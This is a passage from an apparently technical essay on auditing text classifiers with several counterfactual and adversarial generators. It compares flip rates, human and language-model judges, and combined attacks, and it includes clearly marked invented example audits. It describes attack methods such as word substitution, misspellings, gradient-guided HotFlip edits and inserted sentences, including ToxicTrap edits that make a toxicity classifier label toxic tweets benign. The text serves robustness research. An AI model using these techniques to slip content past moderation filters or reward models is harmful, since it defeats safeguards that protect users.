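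CEval's classifier has an accuracy of 89%. If that holds for these reviews, and the classifier rarely got both the original and the edited version wrong, mistakes on the originals would explain 11 of the 19 percentage points missing from the experts' flip rate and 11 of the 15 missing from the crowd workers'. The classifier would then have missed the change of label in only about 8% of the experts' edits and 4% of the crowd workers'. Nguyen and colleagues are right that the classifier is wrong in most of the cases where its prediction didn't flip, but many of these mistakes may be on the original reviews and unrelated to how it responds to edits.

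For SNLI, the flip rate may instead make the classifier look too good. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on all of the roughly 500,000 original training pairs, it labeled 90.4% of the original test pairs correctly but only 64.3% of the edited ones. CEval used a different BERT model, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but some of the flips counted in its 75% flip rate were probably to the wrong label.

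The classifier's confidence is little help in sorting these cases. Nguyen and colleagues found that its probabilities for the human edits clustered near 0 and 1, and they suspect it is overconfident. A mixed review may therefore get as extreme a probability as a clear one.

### Asking people for the right label

The wording of the question affects what raters report. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) criticises studies that ask how similar two texts are, because people may call sentences with different meanings similar if only a few words differ. It proposes asking raters to score from 1 to 5 how strongly they agree that the edit preserved the meaning. That question still doesn't quite fit a robustness test, because replacing "plot" with "script" changes the meaning but not the label. The simplest solution is to show raters the edited text alone and ask for its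 label.

Agreement between raters shows how clearly a text has a correct label. The usual measure is kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. The largest early check of this kind is in *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark that applies 14 attack methods to five language tasks. Five raters labeled each automatically edited text that had passed an initial filter. A text entered the benchmark only if at least four of them chose its original label.

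The paper's summary states that around 90% of the texts the attacks produced either changed the meaning or misled the raters. That overstates the result, because raters never saw most of the rejected texts. An automatic filter had already removed 60 to 80% of them, either because they changed too many words or because they fooled one classifier but not two others. A text that fools only one classifier can still be valid, and it may be the kind of mistake that someone testing that classifier wants to find.

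Of the texts that raters saw, 30 to 40% failed because the raters disagreed and 20 to 30% because the right label had changed, so roughly half or more failed in total. The filter may also have raised the share of changed labels, since an edit that reverses a review's meaning should flip all three classifiers. Even so, a tester can't assume that an automatic attack has preserved the right label.

TextBugger misspells important words, for example writing "fo01ish" for "foolish". On its versions of film reviews, agreement between raters (kappa) was 0.50, compared with 0.20 to 0.24 for the four other word-level attacks, before any texts were removed for disagreement or a changed label. On an inference task, TextBugger fooled the classifiers on 69% of texts, and TextFooler, which substitutes words with similar embeddings, fooled them on 62%. After all the checks, the success rates fell to 8.9%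 for TextBugger and 1.6% for TextFooler. Readers can usually understand a misspelled word, but a poor synonym may change what the sentence means.

### Letting a language model judge

Human labeling is slow and expensive, so many researchers have a second model, called a judge, label the edited texts instead. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works. They used five Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to write counterfactuals for news topics, film reviews and SNLI pairs. They prompted each model with the guided version of FIZLE and with FLARE, which first looks for the features behind a label and then for the words linked to them.

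Fifteen judge models then labeled the counterfactuals. Some judges were the generator itself, a model from the same family, or a model with the same architecture that had learned from a stronger model's output. Others were unrelated, either with extra training on the dataset (BERT and RoBERTa) or without it (Phi-4 and Mistral Large). Ninety native English speakers also labeled samples of 45 texts per dataset for each generator and method, with at least two people per text. Their kappa was 0.55, usually considered moderate agreement.

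The table shows the share of texts whose label changed, according to several judges and the human raters. Qwen2.5 14B generated all these texts with FIZLE.

| Judge | Relation to generator | News | Film reviews | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | Same model | 58% | 93% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Same family | 69% | 98% | 80% |
| BERT | Unrelated, trained on the dataset | 27% | 87% | 73% |
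| Phi-4 | Unrelated, no extra training | 71% | 93% | 87% |
| Mistral Large | Unrelated, no extra training | 62% | 93% | 82% |
| Human raters | – | 84% | 58% | 100% |

Across the experiments, unrelated judges without extra training matched the raters best. They were closest to the raters about 2.2 times as often as they were furthest away. For unrelated judges trained on the dataset, the ratio was only 0.54, although they were among the most accurate on ordinary texts. On unedited news, for example, BERT scored 95 out of 100 and Phi-4 only 80. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the dataset biases a judge. A trained judge may, for instance, rely on words typical of a topic that the edit left in place.

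In robustness tests, the target classifier is often a model trained on the dataset, and a judge trained on the same data may make the same mistakes. If both labeled edit C positive, the judge would count a faulty flip as correct.

Even the best judges differed from the raters by an average of 22.78 percentage points, and the direction depended on the task. For news, most judges found fewer changed labels than people did, so they would count some correct flips as faulty. For film reviews, they found more in nine of the ten combinations of generator and method, so they would count some faulty flips as correct. A correction based on one task could therefore worsen the results for another.

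The raters may also have made mistakes. They judged that all 450 SNLI edits had changed the label, which is hard to believe when Kaushik and colleagues discarded about 9% of their human-written data. Wang and colleagues suspect that the raters followed conspicuous new words. In one of their examples, Llama 3 70B inserted "stock market" into a baseball report and had the pitcher strike out "14 deals". The intended label was business, but the text is still about a baseball game, so it is best to call such a flip doubtful. The instructions told raters that the study was about how people simulate a model's behaviour, which could have encouraged them to guess the intended label.

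### Different generators, different faults

A generator that returns an edit only when the prediction flips can't reveal a missed change, where the correct label changes but the prediction doesn't. MiCE and GBDA stop once the prediction flips, so only their rare failures could contain a missed change. People and prompted language models usually try to change the correct label without consulting the classifier, so their edits are well suited to finding missed changes. They produce a faulty flip only when they fail to change the correct label but the prediction changes anyway.

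Some of the human edits are subtle enough to be a demanding test. Kaushik and colleagues describe editors who put quotation marks around "deep" and "realistic" to suggest sarcasm, and one who changed the description of a fictional world from "fantastic" to "supposed to be fantastic". A classifier that mostly counts favorable words would miss such changes. A generator that follows the classifier's gradients is unlikely to make them, because it searches for edits that change the prediction.

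Two generators may test different things even when they edit the same detail. One crowd worker who raised a film's rating from 3 to 8 stars also changed "worst" to "wildest", so the words and the number agreed. MiCE changed "7/10" to "4/10" but left all the praise in place, so readers may disagree on whether that review is now negative.

Garbled text makes it even harder to establish the right label. MiCE flipped the classifier's label for the quantum mechanics review with an opening in which an "excellent film has nothing more to say than to condemn quantum mechanics". Few readers could say with confidence whether this is praise. CEval counts both this version and GBDA's as successes. The problem may be worse for short texts. On SNLI, average perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, was 160 for MiCE and 143 for GBDA, compared with 72 for the crowd workers.

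Even if raters agree on the label of a garbled text, a flip is weak evidence about ordinary inputs. The classifier learned from reviews that people wrote, so its behaviour on text nobody would write may have little to do with how it handles a normal change of wording. The exception is a classifier that people try to evade, such as a spam filter. Spammers have good reason to misspell words if customers can still read them, so the filter's response to misspellings matters. The tester should therefore ask whether anyone would plausibly submit the edited text, rather than whether its grammar is correct.

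### Correcting the flip rate

A tester can estimate how many flips are mistakes without having people label every edit:

1. Start with texts that the classifier labels correctly, so that mistakes on the originals don't distort the result. Run every generator on them.
2. Draw a random sample of flips from each generator, and another sample of edits that left the prediction unchanged.
3. Mix the samples with some unedited texts and hide the generator's name, the prediction and the original text. No rater should see two versions of the same text.
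4. Have at least three people label each text, with "unclear" as an option. Count a flip as doubtful if no label wins a clear majority.
5. For each generator, multiply the flip rate by the share of sampled flips that are faulty.

Mixing the generators matters because raters can learn to recognise the patterns of a single method. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang and colleagues gave raters batches of ten texts from the same attack, which may have helped them recognise its patterns. However, the team usefully admitted only raters who had labeled at least 85% of 20 practice texts correctly.

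Suppose a tester runs two generators on 500 reviews that the classifier labels correctly. One is a language model that retries after each failure, and the other is a search that substitutes single words. Raters label 100 flips from each, with these invented results:

| | Language model | Word substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Flips | 450 (90%) | 300 (60%) |
| Correct flips in the sample | 90 | 35 |
| Faulty flips in the sample | 6 | 50 |
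| Doubtful flips in the sample | 4 | 15 |
| Estimated rate of faulty flips | 5.4% | 30% |
| Including doubtful flips | 9% | 39% |

After correction, word substitution exposes a greater weakness in the classifier than the language model does. The language model has the higher raw flip rate, but most of its edits changed the correct label, and the classifier's prediction changed to match. With samples of 100, the 95% confidence intervals for the corrected rates run from about 2% to 11% for the language model and 24% to 36% for word substitution, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

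The unedited reviews show how often the raters are wrong. If their majority label is wrong for 3% of these reviews, about three of the language model's six apparent faults are probably rater errors. The same error rate hardly changes the result for word substitution, because the mistakes in the two directions roughly cancel out.

The language model's edits also left the prediction unchanged on 50 reviews. If raters find that 20 of these edits changed the correct label, the classifier missed a change on 4% of all 500 reviews. The word-substitution search returned only edits that flipped the prediction, so it can't be used to estimate missed changes.

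A judge model can make these estimates more precise if the tester doesn't treat its labels as the truth. The judge labels every flip, and human raters label the random sample as before. The tester calculates the difference between the judge's and the raters' shares of faulty flips in the sample, then uses it to correct the judge's share for all flips. This improves precision only to the extent that the judge and the raters tend to agree on individual texts, and the tester has to calculate the correction separately for each generator and task.

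## Whether several generators find weaknesses that one misses

Nguyen and colleagues recommend using several generators because the generators' edits differ so much. That difference justifies the recommendation only if different edits expose different weaknesses, and two faulty flips can have the same cause. For example, edits A and D of the invented review both show that the classifier responds to praise, so a tester who has seen A learns little from D.

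In *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2024) adapted five published attacks to make a BERT toxicity classifier label toxic tweets as benign. They print six tweets with all five edited versions. In one, about neighbors who hate the writer for smoking weed and blasting music, four attacks replaced "weed" with "weeds", "pot", "smoke" and "wee". The fifth version looks unchanged in print, probably because it contains a look-alike character. In at least five of the six tweets, all the attacks changed the same word. Their replacements mostly differ, but a tester could have learned from any one of them that the label depends on that word. The six tweets may not be typical, and all five attacks start with the words that matter most to the classifier, so some overlap was likely.

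Another generator could still flip texts that the first one left unflipped, find shorter flipping edits, or reveal another kind of trigger, such as a conjunction where the first found only adjectives. The combined flip rate, the share of texts flipped by at least one generator, would measure the first gain. The shortest flipping edit that any generator found for each text would measure the second. None of the comparisons described so far reports either figure, and CEval defines its flip rate and edit distance for one generator at a time. But published results limit how large the first two gains can be.

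### More texts flipped

The combined flip rate is at least the best generator's own rate and at most the sum of all the rates, or 100% if the sum is higher. In CEval, MiCE flipped every IMDB review, so no other generator could add a flip. On SNLI, GBDA flipped 94% of the pairs, so the other generators could add at most 6 percentage points. MiCE flipped 85%, and adding GBDA to it would raise the rate by 9 to 15 points. Llama 2 and CREST flipped 39% each, so their combined rate could be anywhere from 39% to 78%.

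These limits are for correct and faulty flips combined. MiCE's flip on a review may be correct while another generator finds a faulty one on the same review, as edit C does where edit A does not. So even on IMDB, a second generator could have raised the share of reviews with at least one faulty flip, but CEval's flip rates can't show whether one did.

Extra flips may also come from extra attempts, as most of iFlip's seem to have done. Bespalov and colleagues provide further evidence from their attack, ToxicTrap. It replaces the words of a tweet with a placeholder, one at a time, and ranks them by how much this changes the classifier's score. It then edits the words in that order until the classifier labels the tweet benign. The researchers varied which edits ToxicTrap could make and how widely it searched. The wider method, beam search, develops several partly edited versions at once instead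 of one.

| Edits allowed | Search | Toxic tweets flipped | Average queries to the classifier | Average share of words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | One version at a time | 66.7% | 41 | 18.9% |
| Synonyms and misspellings | One version at a time | 72.2% | 48 | 19.4% |
| Synonyms and misspellings | Beam search | 90.1% | 442 | 18.8% |

Allowing misspellings raised the flip rate by 5.5 points. The wider search added another 18 points with the same kinds of edit, but it needed about nine times as many queries. A tester who compares one quick generator with a set of three may therefore mistake the benefit of a longer search for a benefit of variety. On a set of Wikipedia comments, synonyms alone flipped 96.8% of the toxic texts, and adding misspellings raised this only to 99.3%.

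Some of these flips may be correct. In one tweet, the writer thanks God that a band "didnt come back doing some shitty arena tour", and ToxicTrap replaced "shitty" with "lousy". If only the swearing made the tweet offensive, the classifier was right to label the new version benign.

### Shorter edits

A second generator can find shorter edits that flip the classifier's prediction for some texts, even if its edits are longer on average. Suppose one generator flips the predictions for two reviews with edits of 10 and 60 tokens, and another needs 50 tokens for each. The first generator's edits average 35 tokens and the second's average 50, but using the shorter edit for each review lowers the average to 30.

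MiCE's edits on IMDB averaged 38.5 tokens, fewer than those of the other three automatic generators in CEval, though any of the three may have found a shorter edit for some reviews. Human editors offer a clearer gain. The crowd workers flipped 85% of the reviews with edits averaging 25.0 tokens. Suppose a tester took the crowd workers' edit wherever it flipped the classifier and MiCE's edit for the rest. If MiCE's edits on that remaining 15% were of average size, the result would be

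0.85 × 25.0 + 0.15 × 38.5 ≈ 27.0 tokens,

which is 30% below MiCE's own average. The remaining reviews may be harder to flip, but even if MiCE needed twice as many edits there, the average would be about 33. Taking the shorter edit for every review could only lower these figures.

A tester can get some of this gain without another generator. Some changes in a MiCE edit may be unnecessary, so a tester could shorten some edits by undoing the changes one at a time and checking whether the prediction still flips. But this pruning can't turn one edit into an entirely different one. For example, it couldn't produce C from A, because A doesn't change "plot".

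### Other kinds of trigger

Experiments that train classifiers on edited texts give some evidence about the third gain. If a classifier has learned to handle one kind of edit but still fails on another, a test that uses only the first kind will miss the failure.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, took the SNLI pairs that Kaushik and colleagues' crowd workers had edited and grouped them by type of edit. They trained RoBERTa models, each on 700 original pairs and 700 edited versions of a single type. For comparison, they trained another model on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. The table gives each model's accuracy on three types of edit, averaged over five runs.

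| Training data | Insertions | Replaced words | Negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Half with insertions | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% |
| Half with replaced words | 68.6% | 79.7% | 66.0% |
| Half with replaced phrases | 76.4% | 77.1% | 66.8% |

The model trained on insertions would score 4 points higher than the one trained on ordinary pairs on a test made of insertions, but 14 points lower on a test made of negations. A tester who used only one type of edit could therefore pick the wrong classifier. The types do overlap somewhat. Training on replaced phrases also helped slightly with insertions and replaced words, probably because changing a phrase often involves changing a single word.

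Joshi and He explain the failures with a linear model, which multiplies each feature of a text by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a verb and a number both help to show whether a second sentence follows from the first. In one of their examples, two children are eating pizza, and an editor creates a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" in the second sentence. If every edit changes the verb and the label but not the number, each number occurs equally often with either label across the original and edited pairs, so the model gives numbers no weight. It then fails when someone changes "two" to "three". Training on one type of edit can therefore make a classifier ignore features that other edits change, so the gaps in the table may be larger than they would be for a classifier trained on ordinary data.

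Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples while adding types of edit one at a time, and accuracy on MNLI, a similar task with texts from other sources, rose as the number of types grew. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) also found that adding edited pairs to a training set improved accuracy on other datasets in line with the increase in the variety of word sequences, but adding as many ordinary pairs worked just as well. According to the paper, such edits are still useful in testing, where they can fill systematic gaps.

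A single generator can also supply varied edits. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (Balashankar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used only Polyjuice to make eight types of edit to short film-review sentences. A RoBERTa classifier with no training on such edits mislabeled 17 to 21% of the edited sentences, depending on the type. After training on all eight types, it mislabeled 1.4 to 2.2%. When the researchers left one type out of the training, the classifier mislabeled 5.0 to 13.3% of the sentences with that type of edit.

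These figures also give a rough measure of how far the weaknesses overlap. For insertions, the error rate was 17.5% before training, 5.0% after training on the other seven types and 2.0% after training on all eight. The other types therefore achieved 81% of the possible improvement:

(17.5 − 5.0) / (17.5 − 2.0) ≈ 0.81.

For changes to quantities, such as replacing "three" with "many", the same calculation gives 31%. A tester who had used the other seven types would probably have found most of the weaknesses that insertions reveal, but a much smaller share of those that changes to quantities reveal. However, some of the labels behind these error rates look doubtful. The paper's example of a positive sentence is "A dog is embraced by the dog", and its negative counterpart just adds "not".

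Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, found a sharper difference between changing words and inserting text. They studied models that give texts a score instead of a label, including a reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. The word-level attacks edit an irrelevant passage for up to 512 steps and succeed if it reaches first place. The insertion attack adds an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage and succeeds if the score rises at all.

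The researchers trained copies of the reranker against different attacks. One attack makes simple changes, such as misspellings and deleted, repeated or swapped words. Another, HotFlip, uses the model's gradients to choose replacements. A third takes its replacements from a language model, and none of the copies were trained against it. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

| Training | Simple changes | HotFlip | Language-model replacements | Inserted sentence |
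|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 94.2% | 97.9% | 93.8% | 21.1% |
| Simple changes | 75.6% | 95.2% | 90.7% | 23.0% |
| HotFlip | 85.2% | 88.3% | 91.4% | 21.8% |
| Inserted text | 96.2% | 100% | 95.9% | 0.2% |
| Combined | 80.8% | 94.5% | 92.4% | 0.3% |

Training the reranker on simple changes made those changes less effective but gave no protection against inserted sentences. Training it on inserted text almost eliminated its weakness to inserted sentences but left it slightly more vulnerable to word-level attacks. Someone who tested the reranker only with word changes would have seen an improvement after the first kind of training but missed the remaining weakness. If text classifiers behave the same way, testing with GBDA alone would miss a serious weakness, because GBDA can't insert anything.

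The separation was weaker in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers so that developers can use the scores to train it. When Tamber and colleagues trained a reward model on inserted text, the success rate of simple changes also fell, from 93.3% to 85.0%. Two kinds of edit can therefore expose separate weaknesses in one model and partly shared ones in another, so a tester can't settle on a fixed list of kinds of edit that every audit needs.

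### Training against several attacks

If attacks exploit different weaknesses, training a classifier against several should help it withstand more attacks than training it against one. Bespalov and colleagues tested this by retraining their tweet classifier on edited tweets that kept their original labels. One set-up used edits from ToxicTrap, and the other used edits from the five adapted attacks but not ToxicTrap. The researchers then attacked all the classifiers with ToxicTrap. The ranges in the table come from two versions of this attack, one that ranks words by replacing them and one that ranks them by deleting them. F1 measures accuracy by balancing false alarms against missed cases, and is averaged here over the three labels (benign, offensive and hateful).

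| Retraining | ToxicTrap's success rate | F1 on ordinary tweets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71–72% | 0.73 |
| ToxicTrap | 11–22% | 0.74 |
| Five other attacks | 6–8% | 0.685 |

The five-attack classifier resisted ToxicTrap best, even though it had never trained on it. The paper's tables are inconsistent about which version of ToxicTrap produced the 11% figure, but the five-attack classifier did better whichever version it was.

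This is weaker support for variety than it seems, because two of the five other attacks together covered every kind of replacement that the held-out attack, ToxicTrap, makes. One draws on the same 20 nearest synonyms, and the other uses the same four kinds of misspelling. The result shows that a classifier can learn to resist ToxicTrap without training on ToxicTrap's own output, but not that it can resist an unfamiliar kind of edit.

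The amount of training data differed too. The procedure sets a quota of edited tweets for each attack, so five attacks can supply up to five times as many as one. The lower F1 score could also mean that the classifier became more likely to label any tweet toxic. This would make it look more robust, because ToxicTrap succeeds only when the classifier labels a toxic tweet benign. The published averages don't show whether this happened.

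Tamber and colleagues' combined training separates the effects of variety and quantity better. It gave each text one altered version, chosen at random from simple changes, HotFlip replacements and insertions, so the model saw no more edited texts than it would have with a single attack. However, the combined training also added small disturbances to the embeddings, which the training on individual attacks did not.

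For the reward model, attacks succeeded less often after combined training than after training on the same attack alone. Simple changes succeeded 62.7% of the time after combined training, compared with 67.0% after training on simple changes alone, and HotFlip succeeded 64.7% of the time, compared with 68.3% after HotFlip training. For the reranker, training on a single attack gave a slightly lower success rate for that attack. HotFlip succeeded 88.3% of the time after HotFlip training and 94.5% after combined training.

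The language-model replacements are the fairest test because no model trained on them. They succeeded against nearly every model, so the number of edits they needed is more informative than the success rate. For the reward model, combined training raised the average from 49 edits to 83, a modest gain over the 76 reached with the best training on a single attack. For the reranker, combined training brought practically no gain over training on simple changes alone (116 edits compared with 115).

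However, modest gains from training on several generators' counterfactuals don't rule out large gains from testing with them. Training has to fix several weaknesses in one model, and fixing one may interfere with fixing another. Testing only has to find the weaknesses, and those found with one generator still count when another is added.

### Choosing from a pool of counterfactuals

The OpenFact team combined several attack methods in its entry to CheckThat! 2024, a competition on tools for fact-checking. In *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals*, Stępka, Lango and Stefanowski (2024) developed a way to choose one explanation from the output of several counterfactual methods for tabular data. They knew of only one earlier paper, by Guidotti and Ruggieri (2021), that had combined several methods on the same data.

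Their procedure first discards counterfactuals that don't produce the desired prediction or that change something a person can't change. It then scores the rest on measures such as distance from the original and closeness to real cases. It removes any counterfactual if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Finally, it combines the best score on each measure into a hypothetical ideal and selects the remaining counterfactual closest to that ideal.

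Stępka and colleagues report that choosing one counterfactual from a pool produced by several methods gives the best compromise for a wide range of user preferences, and that no single method was superior to the others on any measure. This supports pooling for someone who wants one good explanation. Because the selected counterfactual is a compromise, though, another in the pool may be closer to the original. A tester who wants the smallest edit that flips the label can choose that one instead.

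Selecting by quality can also eliminate the third gain. The step that drops inferior counterfactuals removed about 80% of the candidates on average. If a tester applied it to the invented review with edit distance as the only measure, it would drop A, B and D in favor of C. The tester would keep the neutral noun that causes a faulty flip but lose the evidence about the conjunction in B. For a robustness test, it makes more sense to group the edits by trigger and then find the shortest in each group.

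### What a direct test would look like

A direct test would compare one long search by a single generator, repeated runs of that generator, and runs of several generators, with the same classifier, texts and total number of queries in each case. The number of queries should be large, because Tamber and colleagues found that too few can make models look more robust than they are. Generators that don't query the classifier need a separate limit on computing time.

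Repeated runs of one generator show how much of the gain from adding a second generator comes from trying again. Suppose generator X flips 425 of 500 reviews. Of the 75 it misses, a second run of X flips 15, while generator Y flips 30. Adding Y raises the combined flip rate from 85% to 91%, but another run of X would have raised it to 88%, so only half of the six-point gain is due to the change of method. The researcher could compare the shortest edits in the same way, and should repeat both comparisons with faulty flips alone after people have labeled a sample of the edited texts.

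Kinds of trigger are harder to count because nobody has a complete list of a classifier's weaknesses. A researcher could plant known weaknesses by altering the training reviews so that a neutral noun, a particular number and an irrelevant closing sentence each occur mostly with one label. After checking that the classifier had learned these false cues, the researcher would record which generators exposed each one. The closing sentence would help test generators that can only substitute words. Planted cues may be easier to find than natural ones, so good results would not guarantee good results on an ordinary classifier.

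For an ordinary classifier, the researcher could test each suspected trigger on new texts. If changing "plot" to "script" flips the prediction for only one review, the mistake is isolated, but if it flips a tenth of the reviews that mention a plot, the classifier has a weakness worth fixing. To check whether two generators had found the same weakness, the researcher could retrain the classifier on one generator's edits, correctly labeled, and see whether the other's edits still cause faulty flips. Each generator would have to supply the same number of training edits, or the comparison would again confuse the effect of more varied edits with the effect of more edits.

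A generator's value also depends on which others the tester already has. On SNLI, adding GBDA to MiCE would raise the flip rate by at least 9 points, while adding MiCE to GBDA would raise it by at most 6. A study should therefore report the result for every subset of the generators, or at least for each generator alone and for the full set with each generator left out in turn.

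## Running and reporting an audit with several generators

An audit with several generators produces many results, and a tester who chooses which ones to report after seeing them can make the same classifier look robust or fragile. Most of the procedure therefore consists of decisions made before anyone sees the results.

### Planning and running the audit

1. Draw texts at random from the kind that the classifier will handle. Set aside those it already mislabels and record how many there were. Name any groups to compare, such as positive and negative reviews.
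2. Fix the largest edit that counts, as a number of tokens or a share of the text, and the way to split texts into tokens.
3. Choose generators that find words in different ways. Fix their versions, settings and random seeds, the number of runs, and the number of queries each may send to the classifier.
4. Run every generator on every text and keep every output, including failures.
5. Have people label the edited texts, or a random sample of them, without seeing the generator's name or the prediction.
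6. Calculate each rate over all the texts that remained after step 1.

If a generator accepts a size limit, the tester should set it before the search, since the generator may otherwise return a long edit when a shorter one would have worked. A prompted language model can't reliably keep to a token count, so the tester has to measure its edits afterwards and should record the long ones as over the limit instead of deleting them.

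Dividing by all the texts matters because generators fail in different ways. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) tested whether counterfactuals for tabular data still work after the classifier changes. On a wine dataset, 93.1% of the valid counterfactuals from the ROAR-LIME method survived the changes. But only 72.8% of its outputs had been valid for the original classifier, so 67.8% of requests produced a counterfactual that was valid both before and after the changes. Another method, APΔS, returned nothing for 9.6% of the cases in a breast cancer dataset because its search exceeded the 30-second limit. A faster computer might have produced fewer failures, so a limit on queries is easier to reproduce than a time limit.

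### Ten reviews and three generators

In this invented audit, a tester draws eleven reviews of 50 tokens each and drops the one that the classifier mislabels. Of the remaining ten, reviews 1 to 5 are negative and 6 to 10 are positive. An edit counts if it changes at most 15 tokens. For simplicity, edits only replace words.

The tester uses three generators. Mask uses the classifier's gradients to choose which words to mask, then fills the gaps. Swap replaces single words until the predicted label changes. Prompt is a language model that edits each review once without using the classifier. Mask and Swap return an edit only when it flips the prediction. Each entry below gives the edit distance and the raters' verdict.

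| Review | Mask | Swap | Prompt | Shortest flipping edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, correct flip | 2, faulty flip | 9, correct flip | 2 |
| 2 | 4, correct flip | 3, faulty flip | 8, correct flip | 3 |
| 3 | 4, correct flip | 5, doubtful flip | 7, missed change | 4 |
| 4 | 5, faulty flip | No flip | 12, correct flip | 5 |
| 5 | 3, faulty flip | 1, faulty flip | 10, missed change | 1 |
| 6 | 9, correct flip | No flip | 6, correct flip | 6 |
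| 7 | 12, doubtful flip | No flip | 31, over the limit | 12 |
| 8 | No flip | 4, faulty flip | 3, correct stability | 4 |
| 9 | No flip | 2, correct flip | Returned unchanged | 2 |
| 10 | No flip | No flip | 11, missed change | None found |

Let F(g, i) be 1 if generator g flips text i within the limit and 0 otherwise. For N texts,

flip rate of g = (1/N) · Σᵢ F(g, i),

combined flip rate = (1/N) · Σᵢ max_g F(g, i).

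The maximum is 1 if any generator flips the text. Mask flips seven reviews, Swap six and Prompt four, and together they flip nine. A generator's contribution is the combined rate minus the rate the others reach together. Swap and Prompt flip eight reviews, so Mask adds one. Mask and Prompt flip seven, so Swap adds two. Mask and Swap flip all nine, so Prompt adds none.

The tester can calculate the same figures for faulty flips by setting F(g, i) to 1 only when the flip is faulty.

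| Figure | Mask | Swap | Prompt | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 70% | 60% | 40% | 90% |
| Added to the other two | 10 points | 20 points | 0 | – |
| Average length of the flipping edits | 6.1 | 2.8 | 8.8 | 4.3 |
| Median length over all ten reviews | 7.5 | 4.5 | None | 4 |
| Reviews with a faulty flip | 20% | 40% | 0% | 50% |
| The same, including doubtful flips | 30% | 50% | 0% | 70% |
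| Faulty flips added to the other two | 10 points | 30 points | 0 | – |
| Reviews with a missed change | Unknown | Unknown | 30% | At least 30% |

Mask has the highest flip rate, but Swap finds twice as many faulty flips. Prompt adds no flips, so a tester who judged generators by flips alone would drop it, but only Prompt provides evidence about missed changes. Seven of its edits within the limit changed the correct label, and the classifier missed three of these changes (43%). Mask and Swap can't reveal missed changes, so their entries are "unknown" rather than zero.

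Review 10 is the only one where no generator flipped the classifier's prediction. The prediction should have changed for Prompt's version, because Prompt turned the review negative, but the classifier still called it positive.

The average length of the flipping edits can be misleading when generators flip different texts. Swap's average is 2.8 tokens, while the average of the shortest edits from all three generators is 4.3. The average rose even though no review needed a longer edit, because Mask and Prompt flipped three reviews that Swap couldn't, with edits of 5, 6 and 12 tokens. A median over all ten reviews avoids this problem if the tester treats each unflipped review as needing a longer edit than any found. Adding Mask and Prompt lowers the median from Swap's 4.5 tokens to 4. Prompt alone has no median because it flipped fewer than half the reviews.

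To measure overlap, the tester aligns each pair's edits on the reviews that both generators flipped. Suppose the totals are as follows:

| Pair | Reviews flipped by both | Shared positions, out of those either changed | Shared positions by chance | Same new word | Size-adjusted distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask and Swap | 4 | 4 of 24 | 0.9 | 1 of 4 | 0.82 |
| Mask and Prompt | 4 | 13 of 46 | 4.0 | 5 of 13 | 0.69 |
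| Swap and Prompt | 2 | 1 of 21 | 0.8 | 0 of 1 | 0.95 |

Mask and Prompt share far more positions than expected by chance. Swap and Prompt share about as many as expected by chance, though two reviews are too few to establish a pattern. The tester should then read the edits to see whether Swap's faulty flips have a common trigger, such as neutral nouns.

### How little ten texts settle

A bootstrap interval estimates how much a figure depends on which reviews the tester sampled. The tester draws ten reviews at random from the original ten, allowing repeats and keeping each review's results from all three generators together, then recalculates the figure. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the recalculated figures form the interval.

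For rates, one can work out the result exactly, because the number of flipped reviews in a draw follows a binomial distribution.

| Figure | Value | 95% bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combined flip rate | 90% | 70% to 100% |
| Reviews with a faulty flip | 50% | 20% to 80% |
| Mask's flip rate minus Swap's | 10 points | −30 to 50 points |
| Combined flip rate minus Mask's | 20 points | 0 to 50 points |

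The audit doesn't show whether Mask or Swap flips more reviews of this kind. It also doesn't rule out that the other generators add almost nothing to Mask, since 11% of the draws contain neither of the two reviews that only Swap flipped.

Even these intervals are too narrow. If the generators had flipped all ten reviews, every draw would show 100% and the interval would have no width. The exact binomial interval, which doesn't rely on redrawing the same few texts, runs from 69% to 100% in that case. For nine flips out of ten, it runs from 55% to 99.7%, and for 450 out of 500, from about 87% to 93%. None of these intervals allow for mistakes by the raters.

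### Counting a text as robust only if it survives every attack

The combined rate has a precedent in research on image classifiers. Developers kept publishing defences that resisted the attack they had tried but later failed against another. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. An image counts as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly and still does so under each of the four attacks.

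Two of the attacks are versions of projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the image a small step in a direction that increases the classifier's error, then pulls it back if it has moved too far from the original. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that moves the image across the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses only the classifier's scores. The settings are the same for every classifier, so a developer can't weaken the test by tuning it badly.

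Croce and Hein ran the set of attacks on 49 published deterministic classifiers. For 48 of them, accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 the gap exceeded 10 percentage points. For the remaining classifier, the two figures differed by 0.03 points.

Across the 46 classifiers in the main comparison, combining the four attacks lowered accuracy by at most 2.2 points more than the best single attack did. But the best attack varied, and choosing the wrong one could make a classifier look far more robust than it was. Square Attack did best on handwritten digits, whereas on one classifier of small photographs it left accuracy at 71% and another attack lowered it to 0.5%. In its worst case, even the most reliable of the four left accuracy almost 12 points higher than the best one did. The main benefit of combining attacks was to avoid relying on one that fails.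 The same may be true of text generators, since their ranking also changes from task to task.

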